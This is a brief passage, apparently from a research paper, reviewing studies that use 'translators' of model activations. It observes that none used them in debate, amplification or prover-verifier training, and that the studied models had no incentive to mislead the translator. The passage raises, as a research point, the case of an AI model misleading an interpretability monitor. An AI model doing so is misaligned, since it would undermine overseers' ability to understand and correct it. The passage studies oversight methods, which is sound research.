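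None of these studies used its translator in debate, amplification or prover–verifier training. Kim and Lee did put a translator into a prover–verifier game, but it only rewrote English solutions as other English solutions. Unlike a debater, the target in most experiments on activations had no incentive to mislead the translator.
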